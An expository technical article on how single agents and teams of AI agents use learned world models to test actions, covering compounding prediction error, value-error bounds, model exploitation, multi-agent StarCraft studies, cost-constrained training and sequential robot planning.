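# How far groups of AI agents can rely on learned world models to test actions before taking them

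## How a learned world model is used to test an action, and how its errors grow

A world model predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and a possible action. Engineers can write the model as rules, as chess programmers do, or fit it to data, which makes it a learned world model. An agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions, can use the model to try out an action before taking it. A robot can compare two ways of gripping a glass without breaking a glass, and a program that operates a computer can estimate what clicking a "delete" button would do. Researchers have built learned world models for many settings, including video games, robots, road traffic and the weather. In many of these settings, several agents act at once, sometimes with a shared model or pooled sensor data.

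Testing an action in a learned world model is only as reliable as the model's predictions, which go wrong in ways that researchers understand fairly well. Small errors grow when each prediction becomes the input for the next. An agent that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. When other agents, people or firms also act, the result depends on their choices too, and the model may have no information about those. How far a group of agents can rely on these tests depends on how large these effects are in each case.

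Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). Here s is the present state, a the proposed action, s′ the next state, o′ the next observation and r the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The state summarizes everything in the history that matters for the future. In chess it is little more than the position on the board, while a robot with one camera has to infer it from what the camera has recorded so far. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what the term "world model" covers, and some researchers apply it to any large video generator. A model used to test actions must make predictions that depend on a, because a generator that produces a convincing scene regardless of the action cannot be used to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

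### The planning loop

An agent that plans with a world model repeats the same cycle:

1. It proposes candidates, which may be single actions or short sequences of actions.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts the next state. The model then takes its own prediction as input and predicts the state after that, and so on. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout, and the number of steps it reaches ahead is its horizon.
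3. A scoring function rates each rollout, for example by the reward collected along the way plus an estimate of what will follow.
4. The agent takes the first action of the best-rated candidate, and only the first.
5. It observes the state that really results, drops the old predictions and starts again from the new observation.

One example is WebDreamer, a planner for agents that use websites. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a version that runs three independent simulations of each of three candidate actions. A value function then rates each simulation ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise, and the agent executes the candidate with the highest mean rating. Each real action therefore requires nine simulations and ninety ratings. The method is appealing for safety because a mistake wastes only computing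 time until the agent executes an action.

An agent can also train inside the model before acting. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error in rollouts, then uses that policy in the real world without looking ahead at each step. The same model errors matter in both uses because the agent favours whatever scores well in the model.

### Where the idea came from

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 and 1991 brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A Dyna agent learned a model from real experience and planned with it in the same loop. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to compress and predict the frames of a game,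 then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules. Its model predicts only the quantities that planning needs, such as the value of a position, rather than the screen image. The Dreamer series also trained agents inside a model's predictions, and extended the method to many tasks with one algorithm. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

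Dreamer 4 learned the same task without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, fitted a model to 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They first trained a policy to imitate the recorded players, then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model's rollouts. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, the policy reached every milestone up to the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that imitated the same recordings, starting from a pretrained vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. A human player acting inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the Dreamer 4 model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's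 inventory sometimes change by themselves. Embo (2026), a start-up whose team has worked on Dreamer, announced in November 2026 that it had raised $110 million to build robots that, like Dreamer 4, practise in imagined scenarios, but the announcement included no results.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose that the state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and let e(t) be the distance between the predicted and the true state after t steps. At the next step the model adds a fresh error, because it would be slightly off even if it started from the true state. This is the one-step error, and ε is its upper limit. The model also passes the old error on, since it starts from a state that is already wrong. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two starting states (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). The two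 contributions add up to at most

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

If the starting error is zero, e(1) is at most ε, e(2) is at most ε(1 + L), and e(3) is at most ε(1 + L + L²). After T steps, the bound is ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)), which equals ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1. *ATLAS* (2026) proves the bound in this form, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a related bound for models that predict probabilities. For a one-step error of ε = 0.01, the bound takes the following values.

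| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | just under 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L at 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. With L at 1.1, the bound is still tolerable after ten steps, but after 50 it reaches 11.6. If every state variable runs from 0 to 1, that is larger than the whole range, so the bound rules out no possible error.

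L depends largely on the dynamics of the world being modeled. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl ends up there from nearly any starting point, so earlier errors shrink. A pencil balanced on its tip magnifies even tiny differences in its starting position, so an accurate model of it must magnify them too. Better training can lower ε, but this extends the horizon only modestly. At L = 1.1, halving ε delays any given large error by about seven steps.

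Measured errors do not always grow steeply as rollouts lengthen. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gave four kinds of model ten true steps of a simulated environment, then had each predict the next 90 from its own output. One of them, MoSim, computes each state from the preceding state alone, using learned equations of motion. Its error started low but grew exponentially with the horizon. In the other three, total error changed less as rollouts lengthened. On one task, a spinning object, error fell with time, probably because the object came to rest. The ranking of the models also depended heavily on the environment. Over the 90 steps, MoSim's mean squared error on the spinning object was 0.6, against 342 for the recurrent model from DreamerV3, but on the Atari game Pong MoSim had the worst result of the four. A reliable horizon measured in one environment is therefore a poor guide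 to the horizon in another.

Some designs are meant to slow error growth directly. Hafner and colleagues add slight noise to the past frames that Dreamer 4 takes as input, so that small flaws in its earlier output affect its later predictions less. In the recursion, this lowers L without changing ε.

### From wrong states to wrong values

An agent compares actions by their value, the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

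Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002 how far a wrong model can distort values. Their result, the simulation lemma, compares a fixed policy's value in the model with its value in the real world. Let ε now limit the total variation distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, which is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any single event. If the model has the rewards right, the two values differ by at most

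γε/(1 − γ)².

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a proof in this form. If a model puts a share ε of the probability on the wrong next state, its estimate of the value that follows is off by at most ε times the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), discounted by one step. The same error can recur at every later step, and summing the discounted errors multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

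A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step would be a very good model of most things. But with γ = 0.99, the lemma allows a value error of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, out of a possible 100, so it guarantees very little.

The bound is too loose partly because of its proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the proof lets the model misplace another 1% of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between predicted and true futures, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − ε per step, and derive an exact worst-case value error of 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). In the example that is about 50. They also construct a world where the error is that large. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model the agent has a 1% chance per step of slipping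 into a state that gives no reward. The true value is 100 and the predicted value is about 50, although the model is 99% right at every step. If the agent then chooses the policy that is best in the model, its loss compared with the truly best policy can, by their argument, be up to twice the value error, which brings the limit back to 99.5.

Results in practice are often better than this worst case, which requires errors that push the value in the same direction at every state the agent visits. Many real errors cancel out or affect details that don't change the reward. An agent also only has to rank its candidates correctly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that it picks the best one whenever the gap to the second-best is more than twice the value error. The lemma also uses the largest error over all states, including states that never come up. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement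 Learning* (2022) also gives a version that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. An agent that behaves much like the data-collecting policy is fairly safe, but planning looks for better behaviour than the data contains, and the second term grows as it does so.

### Why planners pick actions that the model overrates

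A delivery robot might have to choose among several routes that all take 20 minutes. Its model predicts each route's time with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of two minutes and averages zero, so the model is unbiased. But the robot takes the route with the shortest predicted time, which is the one the model underestimates most. With 10 routes, that prediction is about 1.5 standard deviations too low, so the predicted time for the 20-minute trip is about 17 minutes. With 1,000 routes, the prediction is about 3.2 standard deviations too low, and the predicted time falls to about 13.5 minutes.

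Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse, and researchers who plan with learned models call it model exploitation. The latter term became standard only after Ha and Schmidhuber's work in 2018, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), but roboticists had seen controllers take advantage of flaws in hand-built simulators since the 1990s. The paper defines exploitation as a reversal in which one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the world.

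*Search or Scoring?* (2026) shows that the overrating grows roughly as σ√(2 log N) for N equally good candidates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The formula gives values slightly above the exact figures of 1.5 and 3.2. Because this growth is slow, searching millions of candidates would add little risk under these assumptions, but the paper warns that real planners break them. Errors depend on the action, and σ increases with distance from the training data. Common search methods also work in rounds, each concentrating on plans that scored well in the last, so the search drifts towards the places where the model is most wrong. The paper also distinguishes between a search that never reaches a working plan and a model that scores a working plan below plans that fail. These failures look alike from outside, but more search can help only with the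 first.

Searching harder can also lead to worse actions when the reward function is learned, even if the dynamics are right. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that chose actions for robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, using a reward function learned from human or synthetic preferences. As the planners searched harder, the true return fell on all but one task. When they used the true reward instead, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task, which suggests that the learned reward caused the decline. Performance deteriorated fastest with a reward function trained on 300 human labels. The usual checks on held-out data did not predict this decline.

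A model can also be too pessimistic about an action, and this error is harder to detect. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) analyses a planner whose model wrongly gives an untried action no chance of success. Every simulated trial fails, so the planner never takes the action and never gets the real experience that could contradict the model. If the action's true chance of success is 30%, a planner with a correct model and ten rollouts would select it 97% of the time, while a planner with the wrong model would never select it, however many rollouts it ran. Extra rollouts reduce the random error in estimating what the model predicts, but they provide no evidence that the prediction is true.

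### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, an algorithm that Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, started rollouts of a few steps from states the agent had visited, and many later systems adopted the practice. DreamerV3 uses rollouts of 15 steps, according to *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026). With short rollouts, the agent cannot foresee anything beyond the last step. A learned estimate of future reward, which has errors of its own, usually fills the gap. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared what several planners predicted for their plans with what they then received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30, so most of the overestimate was already present at the shorter horizon. According to the paper, an overestimate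 of about this size is to be expected because the value estimate was fitted towards the upper end of possible outcomes. Shortening the rollouts further would hardly have reduced it.

Step 5 of the planning loop contains another remedy, re-anchoring the rollout, which means replacing the predicted state with a fresh observation and planning again from there. In the example with L = 1.1, an agent that re-anchors every ten steps with an exact observation keeps the error bound at or below 0.16, compared with 11.6 after 50 steps without re-anchoring. This is probably the most effective remedy, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists periodic re-anchoring among the methods that have proved useful. But the observation arrives after the action, so it can help a robot correct a slightly wrong turn but not undo dropping a glass. Re-anchoring therefore protects least when a single step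 is irreversible, which is when people most want to test an action beforehand.

A model can also predict several steps ahead directly, without using its own predictions as input. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) gives a bound on the value error with two terms, both of which grow with the square of the horizon H for a one-step model. With a multi-step model, one term grows only linearly, and its coefficient at H = 10 falls from 45 to 9. The other term remains quadratic.

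Other methods leave the errors in place and try to detect them. One way is to use an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their starting weights or in their share of the training data. Their predictions tend to agree in situations similar to the training data and diverge where data are scarce, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. The measure is useful if it is calibrated, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten of the rollouts to which the ensemble gives a 90% chance of success should succeed. However, the models' errors can be correlated if they learned from the same recordings, through the same kind of sensor. The models can then agree on a wrong prediction, which makes the measured uncertainty too low. Calibration on past data also may not hold after a distribution shift, a difference between the situations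 in training and those in use.

A planner that has an uncertainty estimate can subtract a penalty from the score of doubtful rollouts. MOReL, a method from 2020, treats any highly uncertain transition as the end of the episode, so no plan can gain reward by passing through it. This pessimism reduces model exploitation when the uncertainty estimate is good, but it also steers the agent away from untried actions that would have been fine, a problem that *Dual-Frontier* describes. The penalty also affects only the quantity that the planner scores. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that a cautious estimate of task return does not make up for a safety objective that the designers left out, and that an uncertainty estimate has no effect if the evaluation rule ignores it. So when investigators blame an accident on the world model, its forecast may have been right, or the planner may have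 ignored its uncertainty estimate.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) turns these considerations into a test of whether a model is good enough to plan with. The test estimates how much the planner should gain over an agent that always takes one fixed action, then subtracts allowances for model error and for straying from the training data. The model passes if the result stays above a small negative tolerance for every fixed action. If it fails, the test shows whether the reason is too much error, too little data near the plan, or too small a predicted gain. The standard is modest because the planner is compared only with agents that never vary their action. Passing also concerns expected performance, so it does not rule out harm in a single run.

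The remaining remedy is to change what the model learns. A network trained to produce realistic video uses much of its capacity on textures and light, and may still get wrong whether the gripper touched the cup. A model can instead be trained to be accurate only on the quantities that planning needs, and MuZero is the classic example. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives a theoretical argument for predicting value directly. When an agent simulates H steps and then evaluates the result, the paper's bound on the loss contains the term Hε, where ε is the one-step error. The term is capped at 1, so a one-step error of 1% can reach the cap by step 100. When a model predicts the value of each candidate directly, the loss is at most twice the model's prediction error, with no factor of H. That error may still be large, since values can be hard to predict. Such a model is also tied to the objective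 it was trained for, so it can't predict a side effect that the reward left out, while a model of the full state might.

### What several agents add

Everything so far concerns one agent in a world that responds only to it. When several agents act at once, the next state depends on their joint action, the combination of actions they all take at that step. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, about 9.8 million, and some 95 trillion possible sequences over two steps. A planner can roll out only a tiny fraction of these sequences. Training data can't cover all the joint actions either. A million recorded steps, even if all began in the same state and no joint action occurred twice, would contain only about a tenth of them. Most joint actions are therefore new to the model, even when each agent's own action is familiar.

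Each agent also observes only part of the state, so it has to infer what the others have seen and what they intend. An error about one agent's position feeds into the predictions for every agent that reacts to it, and researchers have measured this growth in error in teams playing StarCraft. Agents with different designers or goals may not reveal their intentions at all, as in the board game Diplomacy. If the agents learn separate models, those models can also disagree, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that such mismatches between robots in a shared space could cascade into collisions. Using one shared model removes the disagreement, but all the agents then have the same errors.

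Exploitation of model errors also adds up across a team. Suppose ten agents each pick the best-looking of ten equally good plans, the value to the team is the sum of the chosen plans' values, and the model's errors are independent. Each chosen plan is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error, so the team's total is overrated by about 15. If the joint plan were fixed in advance, the errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about three standard deviations.

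The obvious way to avoid testing all 9.8 million combinations is for each agent to test only its own five actions, assuming that the others carry on as expected, which takes 50 checks in total. But these separate checks can miss problems caused by the actions in combination, even when every prediction is perfect. Suppose that two agents can spend from an account that holds 100. At the same moment, each simulates a payment of 70, predicts a balance of 30 and finds the payment safe. Both then pay, and the account is overdrawn by 40.

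None of the remedies for a single agent would have caught this. The one-step error was zero, the horizon was one step, and neither agent picked an overrated action from a long list. Every model in an ensemble would have predicted 30. Each rollout correctly predicted what would happen if the other agent did nothing, but both agents acted.

Re-anchoring helps if the agents take turns. Once the first payment has gone through, the second agent observes a balance of 30 and drops its plan. If they act simultaneously, either somebody has to check the combined 140 against the balance of 100 before any money leaves, or the first agent's approval has to reserve its 70 so that the second agent's rollout starts from 30. A fixed allowance of 50 each would also prevent the overdraft, but it would block a single payment of 70 even when the account could cover it. A shared check makes agents wait for one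 another, and it covers only payments that go through it, so a standing order that neither agent knows about could still overdraw the account.

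## StarCraft teams that train inside a learned model

Units in a battle in the video game StarCraft II can make the same mistake as the two agents with one account. If three units fire at an enemy that one shot would kill, two shots are wasted, even though each unit correctly predicted that its own shot would be enough. Much of the research on world models for teams uses such battles. In 2019, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues released a standard set, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each friendly unit is an agent that observes only its surroundings and, at each step, moves, attacks or stops. The name of a battle, or map, usually lists the units on both sides. On 8m, eight Marines fight eight Marines. On 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots, which have to come close to attack.

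The battles suit this research because each unit sees only part of the battlefield, winning takes coordination, and a lost battle harms nobody. The enemy follows the game's own script, so only the teammates change their behaviour during training. In this respect the battles are easier than many real settings.

The team plays some battles, fits a world model to the recordings, trains its policies in rollouts that start from recorded situations, and then plays again with the new policies. Most of these systems use the model only for training, not during the battle. Training this way means the team needs far fewer real battles. In *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) allowed each method 200,000 steps of the real game on 3s_vs_5z. Their system, MARIE, reached a median win rate of 88.6% over four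 training runs, while three methods that learn without a world model had a median of zero.

### One model or several

The most direct design is a single model of the whole team, which predicts every unit's next observation from all the units' observations and actions. It can represent any interaction between units, but it has to cover every combination of their actions. Zhang and colleagues built a version of MARIE this way. It needed at least four times as many parameters and more than twice the computing time for the same number of game steps. It learned well with two units, but much more slowly on maps with more than three.

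Modeling each unit separately takes less computation. The model predicts a unit's next observation from that unit's own history, and all the units can share one network. But the model has no information about what the other units do. If a teammate kills the Zealot in front of a unit, nothing in that unit's record explains the death. The teammates' policies also change during training, so the same situation leads to different results in recordings made at different times. When Zhang and colleagues removed the exchange of information between units from MARIE, the win rate hardly changed on a map with three units but fell markedly on maps with more.

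MAMBA, which Vladimir Egorov and Aleksei Shpilman published in 2022, gives each unit its own world model. Before each prediction, an attention mechanism (a learned weighting) combines the states and latest actions of all the units into a summary for each unit's model. According to *Models as Agents* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), MAMBA was the first method with a world model to cut the number of game steps needed on these maps by a factor of ten. But its units also exchange messages during the real battle, so they depend on a working communication channel. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained a descendant of MAMBA with messages and then had the agents act without them. On a simulated two-legged robot whose joints are controlled by two agents, the mean reward fell from 2,527 to 982, with results varying widely between runs.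 There was no clear loss on two versions of a four-legged robot.

MARIE combines local prediction with information from the whole team. Each step of a rollout works as follows:

1. Each unit's policy chooses an action from the unit's current predicted observation.
2. An encoder turns each observation into a short series of symbols from a learned codebook.
3. An aggregation network reads the symbols and actions of all the units and produces one summary per unit.
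4. A Transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes one unit's history and summaries and predicts its next observation symbol by symbol, along with its reward and the chance that its episode ends.
5. A decoder turns the symbols back into an observation, and the next step begins.

The input to the aggregation network grows only linearly with the number of units. Each policy needs only its own unit's observations, so in the real battle the units act without exchanging messages or running the Transformer. However, long rollouts are slow because the model produces one symbol at a time.

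Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the aggregation network with a prediction of teammates' actions. Their system, MATWM, uses one unit's history to estimate the probability of every action for each teammate. They report that this needs almost the same amount of computation whatever the team's size. Each unit trains in its own rollout, and these rollouts can contradict each other. For example, a Zealot that has died in one may still be fighting in another. Over 12 maps, MATWM had a mean win rate of 61.1%, compared with 57.1% for MARIE and 45.4% for MAMBA. With four training runs per map and standard deviations of up to 28 points, the small lead over MARIE could be due to chance.

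The teammates in MATWM's rollouts may also behave as the real ones used to, because the predictor learns from recorded battles and the policies have changed since then. For example, a Stalker could learn to cover a teammate that charges ahead when the real teammate has already learned to hold back. Deihim and colleagues raise this problem as a hypothesis and respond by training the model mostly on recent recordings, with weights that fall exponentially with age. This reduces the lag between simulated and real teammates but can't remove it, because every recording predates the latest change in policy.

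### How an error spreads from unit to unit

Connecting the units' models gives each one information it would otherwise lack, but it also lets errors spread between them. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study how errors accumulate in models of systems with linked parts. Their error bounds depend on both the pattern of links and the learned dynamics.

A simplified case shows why the pattern matters. Suppose each unit's error at the next step is 0.3 times the sum of the current errors of the units linked to it. The link matrix has a 1 wherever two units are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and its spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The team's error can then grow at each step by a factor of up to 0.3 times the spectral radius. This factor plays the role of L in the single-model recursion. For ten units, the values are as follows.

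| Links among ten units | Spectral radius | Growth factor (0.3 × spectral radius) |
|---|---|---|
| A chain, each unit linked to its neighbours | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| A star, one unit linked to the other nine | 3 | 0.9 |
| Every unit linked to every other | 9 | 2.7 |

Errors fade in the chain and the star but can nearly triple at each step when all the units are linked. These figures apply when each unit adds up what it receives. If it takes an average instead, the spectral radius is 1 and the growth factor is 0.3 for all three patterns. Attention mechanisms like MAMBA's use weights that add up to 1, so a larger team need not mean faster error growth.

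The links can also change, as they do in a battle when units move in and out of range. If the links are fixed, only errors about the units accumulate, but if the model has to predict the links too, a wrong state can produce a wrong link, which then produces another wrong state. For example, a model that places a Stalker slightly too far forward may predict that a Zealot attacks it, which changes the rest of the predicted battle. In experiments on artificial networks and on groups of different agents, Song and Cai found that errors and the resulting losses in planning grew with the horizon, and that training on changing links was important wherever links changed. They also trained a model with spectral regularization (a penalty meant to limit how strongly the network amplifies errors), a consistency requirement over whole rollouts, and extra weight on critical parts. Its long rollouts were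 more stable, with no loss of one-step accuracy.

Wu and colleagues' method, MAG, addresses the spread of errors in MAMBA. Training normally minimizes each model's one-step error, without regard to how a prediction affects the other models later. Suppose one unit's model assigns equal probability to two next positions. The first may lead the team into situations that the other models predict well, and the second into situations that they predict badly. MAG applies the planning loop to choose between such predictions instead of between actions. At each step of a rollout, it draws several candidate predictions for the whole team, extends each by a few steps under the current policies, and keeps the first step of the candidate with the lowest estimated total error.

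On 2c_vs_64zg, where two walking machines face 64 small attackers, MAG's error was slightly larger than MAMBA's in the first two steps, but its total error became clearly smaller as the rollouts lengthened. However, the neural network that estimated these errors was the same one MAG uses to choose among its candidates, which gave MAG an advantage for the same reason that a planner overrates the plan it selects. The win rates are better evidence because they come from the real game. Wu and colleagues report that MAG did better than MAMBA on all eight maps they tried.

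### How far ahead the predictions help

To compare the models' predictions with recorded battles, Zhang and colleagues had the final policies of MARIE and MAMBA play ten episodes each on 3s_vs_5z and drew 1,000 random segments from the recordings. Each model predicted these segments by feeding its own output back in, and the researchers measured the average absolute error per number in the observation. MAMBA's error grew much faster than MARIE's as the models predicted further ahead. This fits the win rates on that map, where MAMBA won only 10.5% of battles. But on MMM, a map with mixed armies, MARIE won 25% of battles and a method without a world model won 88%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that short-term reactions are enough there.

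*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) also uses its model during the battle, with each unit running the planning loop at every step. To predict the other units without messages, each unit first learns to infer the goal and the estimate of the situation behind its own actions, and checks whether that goal and estimate would lead to the same actions again. It then applies this inference to its teammates' actions. The paper includes a proof that the inferred goal is correct if the teammate acts enough like the observer would with the same goal. The more the teammate differs, the longer the observer has to watch.

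Wang and colleagues tested rollouts of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps on eight maps. Win rates for both MetaMind and MARIE generally rose from 5 to 15 steps. The benefit shrank at 20 steps, which they attribute to compounding error and growing uncertainty, and they chose 15. Based on the episode lengths Shmueli and Shperberg report, a battle on the 8m map lasts about 33 steps, so a 15-step rollout covers a little under half of it.

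The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. For 2c_vs_64zg, Wang and colleagues report a win rate of 43.0% in one place and 29.8% in another. Results for the same system also differ widely between research groups. With 100,000 game steps on MMM, MARIE won 25% of battles in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 83% in Wang and colleagues'.

Wang and colleagues also tested how a trained team handles an unfamiliar teammate by replacing one unit with a unit from a different training run. The rules of the game stayed the same, so the distribution shift came only from the new unit's behavior. Averaged over eight maps, the median win rate was 62.7% for MetaMind, which could adjust its inference after a few interactions, and 25.9% for MARIE. Evidently, a team model can be accurate for the partners it trained with and still fail with another competent partner.

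### Keeping to a cost limit inside the model

A policy trained only to win will sacrifice units if that helps. Shmueli and Shperberg required the team to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost per episode at or below a limit d. In the StarCraft battles, the cost is the number of friendly units lost. If enemies remain at the end, the surviving friendly units generally count too, which stops the team from meeting the limit by hiding.

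Their system, CA-MAMBA, adds a network to MAMBA that predicts the cost of each step. The policies train in rollouts of 14 steps on predicted reward minus β times predicted cost, after both have been put on the same scale. The number β is the price of cost. After a real episode with cost C, the system adjusts it by the rule

β ← max(0, β + α(C − d)),

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the real team exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

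With 100,000 game steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than two constrained methods without a world model on 23 of 24 combinations of map and limit, and a higher win rate on 22. The stronger of those two methods typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match it. But CA-MAMBA needed more computing time. On the 8m map, it took about 16 hours to run 100,000 steps, while the stronger of the other methods ran a million in about six hours. The world model is therefore worth using mainly where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

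No method achieved zero losses with 100,000 steps, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 limits above zero. This was partly because the model underestimated the policies' costs. Shmueli and Shperberg compared predicted and real cost over 14 steps in 18 training runs, three on 8m and 15 on the two-legged robot, which incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. The prediction was too low in 17 runs, and in the remaining run the real cost was almost zero. On 8m, with β set by the rule above and a limit of zero, the model predicted a cost of 0.73 when the real cost was 1.08, a shortfall of 33%. On the robot, with a limit of 25, the shortfall averaged 35% but was 4%, 23% and 68% in the three runs, so raising every prediction by the same percentage would not correct the problem.

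Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the gap equals the sum of two kinds of error along the real team's path: errors in the predicted cost of the present step, and errors in the predicted next state, measured by their effect on later cost. On 8m, the predicted cost of the present step was off by less than 1%, but the predicted next states led to 7% to 8% less future cost than the real ones, so the model underestimated how dangerous the next situation would be. On the robot, the measured errors of both kinds explained only about a tenth of the gap.

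Model exploitation would make the predicted cost too low, since the policies train to lower it. But on the 8m map, with a cost limit of four, the predicted future cost was too low under every method of setting the penalty weight, including fixing it at zero. With a weight of zero, the policy gains nothing directly from a low predicted cost. It may still gain from rollouts in which too many of its units survive, because survivors help it win.

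### Why the training logs give no safety margin

If the size of the model's error were known, the team could leave a margin below the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg derive such a margin by adapting the simulation lemma. For 14 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the gap between real and predicted cost is at most

13.1·ε_c + 83.2·c_max·ε_P.

Here ε_c bounds the average error in the predicted cost of a step, c_max is the largest possible cost of a step, and ε_P bounds the average total variation distance between the predicted and the real next state. No model can be wrong by more than 13.1·c_max over the 14 steps, so the margin is useless once ε_P exceeds 0.16.

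The training logs aren't enough to show that ε_P is below 0.16. They record how far the estimate of each unit's state shifts when the next observation arrives, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence D. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2). The logged values of D run from 3.2 to 6.5, so this bound is always at least 1.27. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound adds no information.

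A perfect model wouldn't pass this check either. Suppose a model correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Once the coin has landed, the estimate moves to 100% for one side, so D is ln 2, or 0.69, and the bound is 0.59. Shmueli and Shperberg also estimated the shift directly as a total variation distance and found about 0.66 per unit on 8m and 0.73 per agent on the robot with the limit of 25. These figures have the same defect, because the correct model of the coin would score 0.5.

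The condition is stricter for a team because the bound on the team's error adds up the errors of all the units, so eight Marines would have to average below 0.02 each. The bound also includes a term for correlations between units, because MAMBA and its descendants draw each unit's next state independently. If a shot is certain to hit exactly one of two Marines, with equal chances, a model can correctly give each a 50% chance of being hit. But drawing the two outcomes independently produces a 25% chance that both are hit and a 25% chance that neither is, so the total variation distance between the predicted and true joint distributions is 0.5.

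This is why CA-MAMBA sets its penalty weight from the cost measured in the actual game. SafeDreamer, an earlier single-agent method, uses the predicted cost when it trains a policy inside its model. Shmueli and Shperberg compared several rules for setting the weight on the 8m map, with a cost limit of zero and three runs per rule.

| How the price is set | Units lost (cost) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
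| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From predicted cost | 2.49 | 95% |
| From real cost | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

Basing the penalty on predicted rather than real cost made a difference within the spread of the runs. Any moderate penalty had a larger effect, cutting the losses by more than half, so the model's cost predictions were good enough to make the policies safer, even though they were too low. At a penalty of 5, the units learned to avoid combat, and nearly every battle ran out of time at full cost.

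Because the system sets the penalty for unsafe actions from real cost, it adjusts the penalty only after the team has incurred that cost, which is a drawback for testing actions in advance. On one version of the four-legged robot, CA-MAMBA accumulated more cost above the limit during training than one of the methods without a world model. If the world model fails to predict that an action is unsafe, the penalty can also keep rising indefinitely while the policy continues to choose that action. Where even one violation is unacceptable, Shmueli and Shperberg recommend adding a shield that checks each action before the team takes it and replaces it if a safety model predicts a violation. The shield's guarantees depend on how accurate that safety model is.

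## Robots that pass their predicted movements to one another

The two agents with one account could have avoided the overdraft if one had sent its plan to the other first. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots. In its system, SeqWM, each robot has its own learned world model, and the robots plan one after another. The lead robot plans a few steps ahead and sends its planned actions and predicted states to the next robot, which uses them as inputs to its own predictions. That robot then passes both plans to the next, and so on. The robots plan with their models at every step of the task, whereas most of the StarCraft teams used theirs only for training.

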